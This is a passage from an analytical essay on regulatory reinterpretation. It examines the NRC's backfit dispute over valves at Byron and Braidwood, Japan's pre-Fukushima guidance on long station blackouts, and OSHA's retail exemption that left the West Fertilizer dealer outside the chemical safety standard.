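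This is good evidence that the remedy was feasible and that others in the industry had taken the problem seriously well before 2005. It is weaker evidence of what proof the NRC required for a safety valve, because a licensee may choose a better solution than the rules require, and these five upgraded a different kind of valve.

Miranda also disputes the test data. According to his chronology, NRC staff re-examined the tests after McCree's decision and reported in September 2017 that they had "no confidence" in the premise McCree had relied on. If so, the panel may have been right about the backfit rule even though the 2001 reviewers were wrong about the valves. The 1985 explanation leaves a gap here, because the reviewers apparently knew which tests EPRI had run but may have drawn a conclusion that the results could not support. Miranda considers this the kind of error that the compliance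 exception exists to correct, whether the licensee or the NRC made it. The panel treated the 2001 conclusion as a reasonable judgement, so a later, better judgement would count as a new position.

Even if the valve doesn't stick, there is another objection, because the 1973 standard also requires that a plant be able to return to operation after a Condition II event. Jackson's evaluation, for which Miranda was the contact, warns that water could damage a steam valve and spill into the containment building, delaying the restart. The draft panel report treats the staff's concerns as settled once the valve closes, which doesn't fully address the risk of delay.

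In November 2016 Miranda petitioned the NRC to take enforcement action. Exelon had argued in its safety analysis report that water would leave through an open valve no faster than the emergency pumps supplied it, so the event would be only a leak. At a March 2017 meeting with the agency's petition review board, Miranda called this the "coffee cup model", in which coffee runs over the brim exactly as fast as someone pours it (NRC, *10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Board RE Braidwood/Byron*, 2017). But a reactor's cooling system is at about 2,250 pounds per square inch, and he had calculated that far more water would escape through the valve than the pumps could replace.

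The review board had recommended rejecting the petition, saying that the NRC had already reviewed and resolved the issues and that Miranda had supplied no significant new information. The board's chairman, Michael Case, told him this did not mean his concerns lacked merit. Miranda replied that the agency could not have considered some of the material before, because he had written it himself, and that a single unresolved point should be enough for a review. His complaint about the procedure was fair, because an earlier decision about whether the NRC could use the compliance exception had not necessarily resolved every engineering question in his petition.

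He also notes that McCree and the panel's chairman telephoned Exelon's general counsel in June 2016, and that the panel reported without holding a public meeting, although the first appeal had included one. Exelon's side also had concerns about fairness. *Facility-Specific & Compliance Backfits*, a set of slides describing the company's experience while the second appeal was pending, calls for staff and licensee to have an equal opportunity to present their case to an independent panel.

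### How the NRC rewrote its guidance

A week after Exelon's second appeal, McCree asked the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a group of senior NRC managers, to assess how the agency handled backfits. In June 2017 the committee reported that the existing guidance was generally still effective and clear. The NRC nevertheless rewrote Management Directive 8.4, its internal policy on backfitting, and in 2020 asked for comments on a draft revision of the 1990 manual, NUREG-1409.

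Under the draft, staff must first ask whether a change is necessary for adequate protection, and only then whether the compliance exception applies. The draft also allows that safety significance "can weigh heavily" even in a compliance case, especially if the licensee has spent money in reliance on the NRC's earlier position. Miranda objected that neither cost nor safety significance is relevant to whether to correct an error. The 1990 manual supports him on cost. The rule requires no cost justification in compliance cases, as the draft acknowledged, and the exception's text in the eCFR was still unqualified in July 2026. But if reviewers follow the draft's advice, they will use the exception less often than its wording allows. The commissioners' 1985 explanation gives some support for caution, although it based the limit on the kind of error, not on how much the licensee had spent.

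The rewritten guidance also covers "forward fitting", in which the NRC approves a licensee's request to change its licence only if the licensee meets a new requirement or interpretation it did not ask for. Staff must show that the new condition is directly connected to the request and essential to deciding whether the request is acceptable. Miranda argued that the NRC could not create such limits, or a right to appeal under them, through guidance alone, because no regulation mentions forward fitting.

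Miranda counted ten offices with backfitting responsibilities in 2017 and only two in the draft, and he expected fewer reviewers to find fewer problems. The draft did not mention Byron and Braidwood, a case he called "a large trove of lessons unlearned". A manual on backfitting should surely have discussed it, whether or not he was right about the valves.

### The 2018 dispute over test intervals

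Byron was soon in another dispute over a stricter reading. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* gives the industry's account. More than 80 percent of operating US reactors had adopted a programme that lets the licensee decide how often to test certain equipment under NRC-endorsed guidance. Byron had used it to make 14 changes. The NRC cited the plant for a violation, saying that such changes also needed a review under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on plant changes. Exelon appealed, and the NRC's regional office upheld the violation.

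NEI wrote to the NRC in February 2018 and argued its case at a public meeting in March. On 20 July the agency replied that its earlier position had been wrong and withdrew the violation. NEI says that more than 270 changes across the industry would otherwise have needed a 50.59 review, with little if any measurable benefit to safety. NEI had an obvious interest in making that claim, and it exaggerates when it describes the outcome as freedom from NRC oversight, since licensees still had to follow the programme's own controls.

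Even by NEI's account, a single licensee's appeal to the region that had issued the violation was not enough to change the NRC's position. The NRC changed it after a trade body took up the matter for the whole industry. A stricter reading that affected only one plant might have lasted much longer.

### Correcting an old approval

The NRC could correct its inspectors' reading with a letter because the correction reduced what it demanded of licensees. Correcting the valve approvals would have increased its demands, so the backfit rule applied. McCree's decision did not entirely rule out that second correction. The panel noted that Dean's office could still try to show that the change was necessary for adequate protection or a substantial improvement worth its cost. With a benefit of at most 1.5 in 10 million a year, either would have been difficult to show.

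In this case the public probably lost little. The research office had already assumed in its estimate that every overfilled pressurizer would lead to a small loss-of-coolant accident, so the risk remains low even if Miranda is right about the valves. He could reasonably reply that the estimate covers one sequence of events at four reactors, and that if a regulator tolerates many small departures from the ban on escalation, it will gradually lose the protection the ban was meant to provide. The NRC would need to add up those departures to know whether this is happening, but under the backfit rule it reviews them one at a time.

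Letting the regulator reverse itself freely would also harm licensees, who design equipment, train operators and spend money on the basis of its approvals. If a new reviewer's stricter reading could cancel an approval without any showing of benefit, licensees could rely on it only while the staff who gave it remained. The NRC had also specifically approved these plants' assumption of a single spurious actuation in a fire, which is another reason for Exelon to care whether approvals hold. Requiring the agency to show what a reversal would achieve seems a reasonable way to keep approvals stable, provided that somebody looks seriously at the risk.

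The backfit rule is harder to defend where an old error could spread to other plants. Licensees copied one another's fire protection exceptions, and they could cite a doubtful valve approval in the same way. The rule still lets the NRC say publicly that it no longer trusts a set of test results, as long as it does not order an approved plant to change. Such a statement would warn reviewers against relying on the same tests for another plant. At Byron and Braidwood, the staff could question the valves again if the licensee asked for a related change to its licence. Under the new guidance on forward fitting, however, they would have to show that the valves were essential to that request.

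## Japan's guidance on long power failures before Fukushima

NRC staff tried to withdraw their approval of the valves at Byron and Braidwood once they doubted it. In Japan, a government commission reexamined and kept questionable guidance in the early 1990s that allowed designers of nuclear plants to disregard long power failures. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

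### Why a reactor needs power after it shuts down

A reactor still produces heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. Large electric pumps carry this heat away. They run on alternating current (AC), which normally comes from the grid, with diesel generators at the plant as backup. A station blackout is the loss of both power sources.

Batteries then supply the only electricity left, as direct current (DC), which Okamoto (2021) calls "the last bastion" in *Discussion on Station Blackout*. They cannot drive the large pumps, but they can power the instruments and control cooling equipment that runs on the reactor's own steam. Once the batteries run down, operators lose both the instrument readings and control of that equipment.

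*Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021) cites a US computer analysis of a long power failure at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose reactors resemble those at Fukushima Daiichi. The analysis assumed that batteries would keep the cooling going for six hours. In the simulation, the water fell to the top of the fuel after about 15 to 17 hours, and the core began to melt about two hours later. On those figures, staff would have less than a day to restore power or find another way to cool the fuel.

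### Guideline 27 and its commentary

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) issued its safety design guide in August 1990. The NSC wrote such guides for its own second check of the regulator's safety reviews, but the regulator also used them, according to *Matters to Be Considered in Preventing Accidents and Limiting Damage*, a chapter of the government inquiry's interim report on Fukushima.

Guideline 27 required designers to ensure that the reactor could shut down safely and stay cool in a "short-term total AC (alternating current) power loss". In a note to the guideline, the NSC added that "no particular considerations are necessary against a long-term total AC power loss", because it expected workers to repair the transmission lines or the emergency AC supply. The English wording is from the Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011).

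Miyasaka also quotes a sentence in the commentary that exempted designers from anticipating any total loss of AC power if the emergency equipment was highly reliable, for example because it was always running. A company with reliable enough generators could therefore argue that it did not have to design its plant for even a short blackout.

An NSC spokesman told The Japan Times in 2011 that the guide wasn't binding. Kenzo Miya, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, replied in effect that this made little difference, because companies had to follow it strictly to get permission to build a plant.

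People interpreted "short-term" to mean 30 minutes, although the guide did not define the term or give that figure. An NSC subcommittee that reviewed the guide after the accident described the old requirement as covering a blackout of "at least 30 minutes". *Nuclear power plant collusion*, a 2012 Japan Times editorial, gives 30 minutes as the point beyond which designers no longer had to consider blackouts. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company that must provide for 30 minutes and may ignore anything long has little reason to provide for 40.

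According to Miyasaka, the NSC had carried Guideline 27 over unchanged from Guideline 9 of a 1977 guide, so the requirement was 34 years old when the tsunami struck. It was not unusual at first, as the NRC also once considered a simultaneous loss of grid and on-site AC power "incredible" and did not ask designers to plan for it.

The NSC's reason, like the low estimates for two valves on one cable, depends on the failures being unrelated. Suppose a plant has two generators and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a loss of the grid leads to a blackout one time in 10,000. But if one grid failure in 100 comes with a flood that disables both generators, the chance is just over one in 100, about a hundred times as high. The flood would also delay the repairs the NSC was relying on.

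### The working group of 1991 to 1993

The NRC changed its mind after studying plant data and risk analyses. Under a rule it adopted in 1988, every US plant must be able to withstand a station blackout for a specified time and recover from it. According to the text on FindLaw, that time depends on how many backup AC sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the grid is likely to fail, and how long it would probably take to restore grid power. Electricity Forum's *Long outages pose risk to U.S. reactors* reports that 93 US reactors were designed to withstand a blackout for four hours and 11 for eight. France had also required measures against blackouts by the mid-1980s.

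In response to these foreign rules, the NSC set up a working group in 1991 to consider revising its own guidance. The members were five experts and officials from Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, Kansai Electric Power, and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. The group compared blackouts in the United States and elsewhere with Japan's record. In its report of 11 June 1993, the group judged that a blackout was less likely in Japan because its power supplies were more reliable, and that a blackout there would very probably not lead to a severe accident because grid power would soon return.

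The group recorded in the report that the United States and France had imposed requirements for long blackouts. It also wanted operators to train for blackouts, and each plant to have its own estimate of how likely a blackout was to damage the core. Miyasaka writes that these points were "completely forgotten". They did not appear in the guide, and its commentary did not change.

In June 2012 the NSC released papers showing how the group had arrived at its justification. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) describes an October 1992 document in which the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why nobody needed to consider measures against blackouts longer than 30 minutes. TEPCO answered that proper management would ensure sufficient safety, and the group included a text by TEPCO in its report.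 Kansai Electric called the risk extremely low and saw no need to mention it in the guideline. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC when the papers came out, apologised and said it had been inappropriate to let power companies help write the draft.

The sentence about long blackouts had been in the commentary since 1990, and TEPCO supplied new reasons for leaving it there. The Japan Times report that the NSC adopted TEPCO's claim in its guideline is therefore slightly misleading.

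Regulators can reasonably ask an industry for technical evidence. The NRC used the industry's work on spurious actuations, but its staff also had their own test results. The NSC's secretariat, by contrast, gave the utilities a conclusion and asked them to argue for it. Their answer could show that they were able to defend the guideline, but it was poor evidence that the guideline was right.

In its 2012 conclusions, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, the Japanese parliament's independent inquiry (NAIIC) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traced the root causes to systems that "supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions" rather than to the competence of particular individuals. The 1992 request fits that description closely, although NAIIC was judging the whole relationship between TEPCO and its regulators, and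 this guideline was only a small part of it.

### Why nobody changed the text later

Officials had legal reasons to leave the guidance alone. Opponents of nuclear power had sued to cancel reactor licences, and the government had argued in its defence that plants were safe under the existing rules. Officials later told investigators they had worried that requiring measures against severe accidents would look like an admission that those rules were deficient and the plants defective. Early estimates also put the risk at about one in a million per reactor per year, far better than the international target of one in 10,000 for existing reactors. In May 1992 the NSC encouraged utilities to prepare for severe accidents voluntarily. Their preparations covered faults that began inside a plant, but not earthquakes or floods.

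Events in other countries gave the NSC further chances to reconsider its guidance. In December 1999 the river Gironde flooded part of the Blayais plant in France, and the operator then lengthened the blackout in its scenarios from one day to three. In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost all AC power for nearly two hours after salty sea fog disabled its transmission lines. One of its two emergency generators failed to start, and an electrical fault had damaged the equipment that distributes power from the other. Staff ended the blackout by connecting a spare generator.

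The NSC discussed the Taiwanese case with the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator. A NISA official said that boiling-water reactors, the type used at Fukushima Daiichi, could last at least about eight hours without AC power. Grid failures in Japan usually lasted about 30 minutes, so he thought there was ample time for repairs. The discussion ended there. His figures may well have been right for ordinary grid failures, but Maanshan had shown that working generators are useless if the distribution equipment is broken.

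In October 2008 the NSC met outside experts to discuss preparations for severe accidents at a new reactor, Tomari Unit 3. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, by the government's Investigation Committee, the experts wanted preparations to cover earthquakes and other external events, and the NSC's secretariat passed on their opinions in January 2009. The Investigation Committee could not confirm that any discussion of basic policy followed. Atsuyuki Suzuki, who chaired the NSC at the time, told investigators that a serious attempt would have become "a monumental task". He explained that companies needed at least ten years to win local approval for a reactor, and that adopting newer technology might force them to change what they had first told residents.

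### What a longer requirement would have changed

The tsunami caused a long blackout, but it also flooded switchgear, the panels through which power reaches the plant's equipment, and some of the batteries. This complicates the natural tendency after the accident to blame the guideline. The table uses Okamoto's account to compare the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. It omits Unit 4 because he does not trace that unit's power supply in the same way.

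| Unit | Emergency generators | Switchgear | DC power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lost | Lost | Lost when the tsunami struck | Core damage |
| 3 | Lost | Lost | Partly available until the batteries ran down | Core damage |
| 5 | Lost | Badly damaged | Available; staff recharged the batteries from Unit 6 | Safe shutdown |
| 6 | One survived | Emergency panel survived | Available | No blackout |

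A rule copied from the United States would probably have made little difference. It would have required the plant to withstand a power failure of four or eight hours, and NISA estimated that Japanese boiling-water reactors could already withstand eight. During the accident, the steam-driven cooling systems at Units 2 and 3 ran for more than a day. The equipment could already last much longer than the 30 minutes in the guidance, so raising the figure to eight hours might have required some paperwork but little new equipment.

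At Units 1 and 2, larger batteries in the same rooms would have flooded too. An extra generator would have needed working switchgear, or cables that bypassed it. Unit 3 is the best evidence for a longer requirement, because some of its batteries survived, and recharging them would have given staff time they could have used. Workers recharged Unit 5's batteries on 12 March through a small undamaged part of the panel. Their task was also easier because Unit 5 had already shut down for inspection and was giving off much less heat than Unit 3, which had stopped only about an hour before the blackout.

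Unit 6 kept its power because one air-cooled generator stood high above the ground and an emergency panel inside the reactor building stayed usable. A requirement to withstand a blackout for a set number of hours would not necessarily have led anyone to put equipment in those places. The four factors in the US rule concern the reliability of the grid and the generators, not the possibility that one flood could disable the generators and switchgear together. According to a later NRC record, in October 2011 the agency's commissioners approved work on new rules for prolonged blackouts, so they evidently did not consider the 1988 rule sufficient either.

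A requirement to survive several days without power would have been more useful. A designer who took it seriously would have had to ask what could keep the power off for that long, and would probably have thought of earthquakes and floods. That might have led to generators on higher ground, protected switchgear and cables ready for the battery chargers. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the United States developed B.5.b, an emergency procedure for damaged plants. NISA received briefings on it in 2006 and 2008 but did not pass the information to the power companies, according to *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*.

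None of this would have worked reliably if designers had assumed too small a tsunami. Miyasaka cites a newspaper report that TEPCO had calculated waves of 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the plant, and that its senior management knew by June 2008. The wave in 2011 reached about 14 metres. The low tsunami estimate did more to cause the blackout than Guideline 27 did. The guideline mattered because it gave TEPCO and its regulators little reason to prepare for a long blackout, whatever its cause. A requirement to prepare for a blackout of several days might have saved Unit 3, but it is much less certain that it would have saved Units 1 and 2.

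### A poor judgement, with some drift

Guideline 27 is mostly a case of poor judgement that went uncorrected. It was written to exclude long blackouts, and designers in 2011 were still applying it much as intended. The working group had also directly considered whether to exclude long blackouts, and its members knew that other regulators had reached a different answer.

Ignoring long blackouts was an ordinary judgement in 1977, when American regulators had a similar view, but it was much harder to defend in 1993, after the NRC had examined the evidence and changed its position. Japan's more reliable grid was a fair reason to expect fewer blackouts, and perhaps to require plants to withstand them for fewer hours than the Americans did. It did not justify ignoring long blackouts in a country with frequent earthquakes.

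Interpretation of the guidance drifted somewhat after 1993. Along with its reassuring conclusion, the working group had called for training, plant-by-plant risk studies and attention to new findings. People kept using the conclusion after they had forgotten the rest. A designer who consulted the guide in 2005 would have found permission to ignore long blackouts, without any of the precautions the group had thought necessary.

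### Japan's rules since 2012

The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) had begun to revise the guidance before a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), replaced both the NSC and NISA in September 2012. In the NSC's *Matters to Reflect in the Safety Design Guide and Related Guides* (2012), a subcommittee explained that it had dealt with station blackout first because of the sentence in the commentary. The NRA's new reactor standards came into force on 8 July 2013.

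The provisions on blackouts are now binding regulations. They still need interpretation, but the Nuclear Regulation Authority adopted its own interpretation at the same time, in *Interpretation of the Rules on the Location, Structure and Equipment of Commercial Reactors* (2013). Article 14 deals with a total loss of AC power. Chugoku Electric's *Shimane Unit 2: Equipment for a Total Loss of AC Power* (2021) shows what a company has to work out under that article, including how long the plant must wait for backup power and how much battery capacity it needs until then.

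*Supplying Power from Alternative AC Sources at Shimane Unit 2* describes the resulting arrangements. The batteries can supply power for 24 hours, during which a steam-driven pump keeps water flowing into the reactor. Staff have a list of AC sources to try in order, starting with a gas turbine generator. Generator trucks are further down the list and can plug in on the west or south side of the reactor building. Power can reach the equipment through the normal emergency switchgear or a separate set. The separate set matters most given what happened in 2011, because a plant with spare generators could still be without power if its only switchgear flooded.

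Parliament also changed the law in 2012 to require existing plants to meet new standards. NISA had studied the legal questions as late as 2010 but had not acted. The change made it much easier to admit defects, because the NRA can now accept that a plant met the standards of its time and still require improvements. Under the US backfit rule, by contrast, the regulator must normally justify the cost of a new requirement for an approved plant.

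The NRA allows a grace period for some improvements, including a third permanent DC supply. In June 2026 the NRA secretariat's *Draft Amendments to the Rules on Commercial Reactors and Public Consultation* (2026) proposed starting this period when the NRA confirms that the finished plant is fit for use, rather than when it approves the design and construction plan for the main plant. A reactor could then run for longer before its owner had to install the third supply. There is a reasonable case for this, because construction can use up much of the grace period before a reactor restarts. But the delay applies to a backup for DC power, which Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima Daiichi lost at once and Unit 3 lost when its batteries ran down. The secretariat asked the commissioners to put the draft out for public comment, so people outside the industry could object before the NRA adopted it.

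## The retail exemption in US chemical safety rules

Japan's new regulator adopted its interpretation of the blackout rules at the same time as the rules, but the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) left an important term undefined when it issued its main rule on chemical accidents in February 1992. Four months later, an OSHA official defined the term in a letter to a trade association, and that definition exempted thousands of fertiliser dealers from the rule for 23 years. OSHA withdrew the definition in 2015, after an explosion at one of those dealers, but a court ruled that the agency should have consulted the public first.

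### The standard and its exemption

In 1990, after major chemical accidents in the United States and abroad, Congress directed OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules to prevent more of them. OSHA's rule, the Process Safety Management standard (29 CFR 1910.119), applies to workplaces that hold at least a specified quantity of a listed chemical. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, a fertiliser that dealers store as a liquid under pressure and that can kill people who inhale enough of it.

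The standard has 14 elements, including training, written operating procedures and emergency planning, according to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. An employer must also carry out a process hazard analysis, which examines what could go wrong, what would happen if the safeguards failed, and whether the layout of tanks and buildings adds to the danger.

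OSHA's process safety management standard exempts "retail facilities". *Process Safety Management Retail Exemption Enforcement Policy* (Galassi, 2018), a later memorandum to OSHA's regional offices, quotes the explanation in the standard's preamble. Chemicals at these facilities came "in small volume packages, containers and allotments, making a large release unlikely". OSHA thought its other standards, such as those on flammable liquids and compressed gases, were enough for these facilities. It gave gasoline stations as an example, and few commenters objected.

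A hardware shop selling solvent in cans fits this reasoning well. A gasoline station fits less well because it sells a few gallons at a time but keeps thousands in its tanks, so OSHA may have considered the size of each sale as well as the size of the container. A dealer who fills farmers' trailers from a 12,000-gallon ammonia tank doesn't fit, because both the sales and the tank are large.

### The letter of June 1992

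A month after OSHA published the standard, The Fertilizer Institute, a trade association, asked the agency to confirm in writing that places storing or blending fertiliser for direct sale to end users were retail facilities. Clark (1992), the director of OSHA's enforcement programmes, replied on 19 June. She defined a retail facility as an establishment where "more than half of the income is obtained from direct sales to end users", which became known as the 50 percent test, and wrote that fertiliser businesses meeting it would be exempt.

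Clark did not explain why the new test depended on who bought the chemical, when the preamble's concern had been how much could escape at once. She did mention that the dealers already complied with OSHA's separate ammonia storage standard, 29 CFR 1910.111, which is consistent with the preamble's point about relying on other standards. Unlike the NRC's reply about "any one spurious actuation", her letter answered the same question that people later used it to settle, so OSHA knew from the start that it was exempting ammonia dealers.

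Other companies soon asked about their own cases. A Honolulu firm that made 70 to 80 percent of its sales to end users asked OSHA to confirm that it was exempt, but OSHA (1992) replied that the firm's letter did not include enough information to tell. OSHA (1994) repeated the test to Cenex, a farm supplier with ten locations that sold ammonia to farmers. By 1995, the test was in the directive that OSHA's inspectors used to enforce the standard. OSHA (1995) noted in another letter that companies that assembled perforating guns, which are explosive devices, were also claiming the exemption because they sold the guns to end users. The wording of the test gave these companies a basis for their claim, even though making explosive devices is very different from running a gasoline station.

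In 2005 a consultant asked OSHA whether the test for the retail exemption counted income from everything a business sold. OSHA (2005) answered that it counted only income from the covered chemical. The difference could decide whether a dealer was exempt.

| | Dealer A | Dealer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia in stock | 100,000 pounds | 15,000 pounds |
| Ammonia sales to farmers | $700,000 | $400,000 |
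| Ammonia sales to other dealers | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Seed sales to farmers | None | $2 million |
| Share of all income from end users | 70% | 80% |
| Share of ammonia income from end users | 70% | 40% |

Dealer A has ten times the threshold quantity of ammonia in its tanks but is exempt on either calculation. Dealer B has much less. It is exempt if its seed sales count, as Clark's wording suggests, but under the 2005 answer it must comply with the whole standard. If one of Dealer A's customers began reselling the ammonia instead of spreading it on fields, Dealer A could lose its exemption too, although its tanks would be no more dangerous than before.

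The 2005 answer was later read into the original letter. Greenberg Traurig's *Recent OSHA Enforcement Regarding the Retail Facility Exemption* (2022) quotes the 1992 definition as if it had always referred only to sales of the chemicals the standard covers.

### The explosion at West

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertiliser and other supplies to farmers in West, a Texas city of about 2,800 people. On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out in its wooden fertiliser building, which had no sprinklers. About 20 minutes after the first reports, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged over 150 off-site buildings. The city's intermediate school, about 550 feet away, was empty at that hour.

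Ammonium nitrate, a solid fertiliser, was not on the standard's list of chemicals. OSHA had included reactive chemicals rated 3 or 4 in a national fire code, but left this one out despite its rating of 3. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s and shelved the idea in 2001, according to preliminary findings by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Even if OSHA had listed it, the company would have been exempt under the 50 percent test.

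The company also had about 34,000 pounds of ammonia on site, more than three times the threshold. Without the exemption, it would have had to do a process hazard analysis for its two ammonia tanks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the analysis would probably have drawn attention to how close the tanks were to the ammonium nitrate, and might have led the company to learn that the ammonium nitrate could explode.

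That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The company already had to review the hazards of its ammonia under EPA's Risk Management Program, a parallel rule with less demanding duties for a site of this kind. Its 2011 plan listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as hazards, but not fire or explosion. The Process Safety Management standard would have required a more thorough analysis, but the company might have overlooked the ammonium nitrate again.

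Another OSHA standard, on explosives and blasting agents, did apply to the ammonium nitrate, but it allowed wooden bins and did not require sprinklers for less than 2,500 tons. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. Better rules for ammonium nitrate, with enforcement, would have protected people more directly than covering the ammonia.

The ammonia tanks did not burst, although responders found a leaking valve. The Chemical Safety Board called this a near miss. The Agricultural Retailers Association, which represents farm suppliers, saw it as evidence that the tanks had "performed as intended", according to Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*. Both descriptions are fair, but a single explosion is a limited test of the tanks. A railcar holding another 100 tons of ammonium nitrate toppled without detonating. If it had detonated, the second blast might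 have put far more force on the tanks.

EPA had interpreted a similar exemption more narrowly. A 1986 emergency planning law exempts fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the ultimate customer, but EPA decided that this did not cover firms that blended bulk fertiliser to order. West did this, so it had to report its chemicals to local officials. In 2012 it told them that it kept up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but there is no sign that anyone planned for an emergency involving it.

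Oregon, which enforces its own version of the standard, had also acted before the explosion. It began applying the standard to retail sellers of ammonia in 2010, according to SAFTENG's *How does OSHA and EPA define "retail establishment"*. Oregon OSHA's policy documents on the standard include an October 2010 letter to large suppliers of farm ammonia.

### The 2015 memorandum

In August 2013 President Obama ordered the Labor Department to identify any changes the retail exemption needed. OSHA asked the public for information that December, and on 22 July 2015 it sent its regional offices a memorandum withdrawing the 50 percent test and every earlier document that relied on it. OSHA explained that the test was "directly contrary to OSHA's original intent", as quoted in the opinion in the court case that followed, *Agricultural Retailers Ass'n v. United States Department of Labor* (Srinivasan,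 2016). Under the memorandum, the exemption would cover only businesses that the Commerce Department classified as retail trade, which sell in small quantities to the general public. OSHA estimated that up to 4,800 facilities would lose the exemption.

The preamble supports OSHA's account of the original intent. The agency had exempted retailers because a large release was unlikely, but a dealer with tens of thousands of pounds of ammonia could have one. The other evidence is less helpful to OSHA. Clark wrote her letter only four months after the agency published the standard, when the people who had worked on it could presumably have told her what they meant. OSHA then repeated her definition for more than two decades. The test may have been a mistake from the beginning, and later letters and the inspectors' directive spread it to more businesses.

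The memorandum also affected EPA's programme, which generally places sites covered by OSHA's standard in the most demanding of its three levels. EPA had to work out its own response, which Matthiessen (2015) sent to the agency's regional offices that November as *EPA Policy on OSHA Reinterpretation of PSM Retail Exemption*.

### The retailers' objections

The Fertilizer Institute and the Agricultural Retailers Association (2015) told a Senate subcommittee that OSHA had not consulted their members, and that they had found out about the change by accident. In their view, the 2013 request for information had not indicated what OSHA was planning. They pointed out that ammonium nitrate, not ammonia, had exploded at West, and argued that OSHA could address any concern about ammonia through its existing storage standard.

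They also thought the change could make people less safe. If the cost made dealers close or merge, they might sell their tanks to farmers, who are exempt from the standard, and trucks might have to carry ammonia farther. Dealers had six months to comply, a period that included harvest and the season for applying ammonia. Kansas, the third-largest ammonia consumer of any state, had only two certified contractors to do the work.

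The groups put the total cost at more than $100 million, including $76 million to upgrade facilities. They had surveyed 32 companies with 363 ammonia sites, of which 240 needed upgrades at an average of $20,000. The $76 million appears to be $20,000 multiplied by all 3,800 dealers that handle ammonia. A third of the surveyed sites had not reported needing an upgrade, and allowing for them reduces the figure to about $50 million. But the groups left out storage tanks without an American Society of Mechanical Engineers data plate, which cost about $45,000 each to recertify and more than $90,000 to replace, so their total may have been about right.

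The missing plates weaken the argument that existing rules were enough. Many surveyed retailers had tanks without them, and the groups acknowledged that retailers had been following state laws, many of which did not meet federal rules. To rely on the existing ammonia standard, OSHA would have needed to enforce it much more actively.

### Why the court required consultation

The two associations and several businesses took OSHA to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. They argued that OSHA had changed the standard itself (Dabbs, 2016, *Agriculture Industry Pushes to Vacate PSM Retail Revision*). OSHA replied that it had only interpreted an existing standard, and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretative rules from public consultation.

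In May 2016, while the case was pending, OSHA took the first step towards a formal revision of the whole standard, in which it would consider adding its new definition of "retail". In the U.S. Department of Labor's *28(j) Letter* (2016), government lawyers told the court that the revision might take more than five years and that the memorandum should stay in effect meanwhile. OSHA had already delayed enforcement until the end of September 2016.

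The court ruled against OSHA on 23 September, in an opinion by Judge Sri Srinivasan. The case concerned the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires OSHA to consult the public before it issues or modifies a "standard". Earlier decisions had defined a standard as a measure to correct a particular hazard, rather than to gather information or detect violations. In 1995 the court had decided that a rule requiring employers to report workplace deaths was not a standard. It had found in 1999 that a programme was one, because it exposed companies to extra inspections unless they adopted specified safety measures.

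Srinivasan looked at the memorandum's practical effect, which would be to make thousands of businesses take new precautions against a known danger, the storage of large quantities of hazardous chemicals for bulk sale. OSHA had said it wanted to prevent incidents like the one at West. The memorandum was therefore a standard. OSHA admitted that it had not followed the procedure for issuing one, so the court struck the memorandum down.

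The court did not decide whether the memorandum was an interpretative rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, because OSHA had to meet the separate procedural requirements of the Occupational Safety and Health Act either way. The court also expressed no view on whether dealers should be exempt. In December it refused to reconsider its ruling, according to Safety+Health's *Court denies OSHA petitions to revisit ruling on PSM retail exemption*.

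### The exemption in 2026

OSHA settled on a new enforcement policy in April 2018. Galassi, then its director of enforcement programmes, told regional offices not to cite businesses under the standard if they belonged to one of three industry categories: wholesalers of grain, other farm products and farm supplies. For other businesses, inspectors were to use their discretion in line with the 1992 preamble.

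Farm suppliers did better under this policy than under the 50 percent test. Dealer B sells most of its ammonia to other dealers, so it could not claim the exemption under OSHA's 2005 answer, but as a farm supply wholesaler it would now be safe from a citation. A dealer in another industry has to persuade an inspector that its business resembles the small-volume retailers OSHA described in 1992. OSHA therefore applies the original intent to every industry except farm supply, although an explosion in that trade prompted its return to that intent.

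The policy also leaves the meaning of "retail" unsettled. In January 2022, the law firm Greenberg Traurig was still asking whether the 50 percent test applied, and the standard did not define the term. OSHA has marked Clark's letter as a historical document that may no longer represent its policy. The 2018 memorandum had no such notice in August 2026, so inspectors probably still follow it.

### Easier to create than to remove

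Clark created the 50 percent test in a short letter, without consulting the public or estimating its effect on safety. Removing the test required a procedure that OSHA expected to take more than five years. OSHA's interpretation letters carry a notice that they "cannot create additional employer obligations", but the notice does not prevent a letter from removing existing ones.

The court's definition of a standard may reinforce this difference. OSHA must consult the public before issuing a document that brings dealers under the rule, because that corrects a hazard, whereas releasing dealers from the rule does not. A lawyer could argue that OSHA should also have consulted the public before issuing Clark's letter, because it modified the standard by releasing so many dealers from it. Nobody raised that argument with the court in 2016, because the retailers had no reason to challenge the letter.

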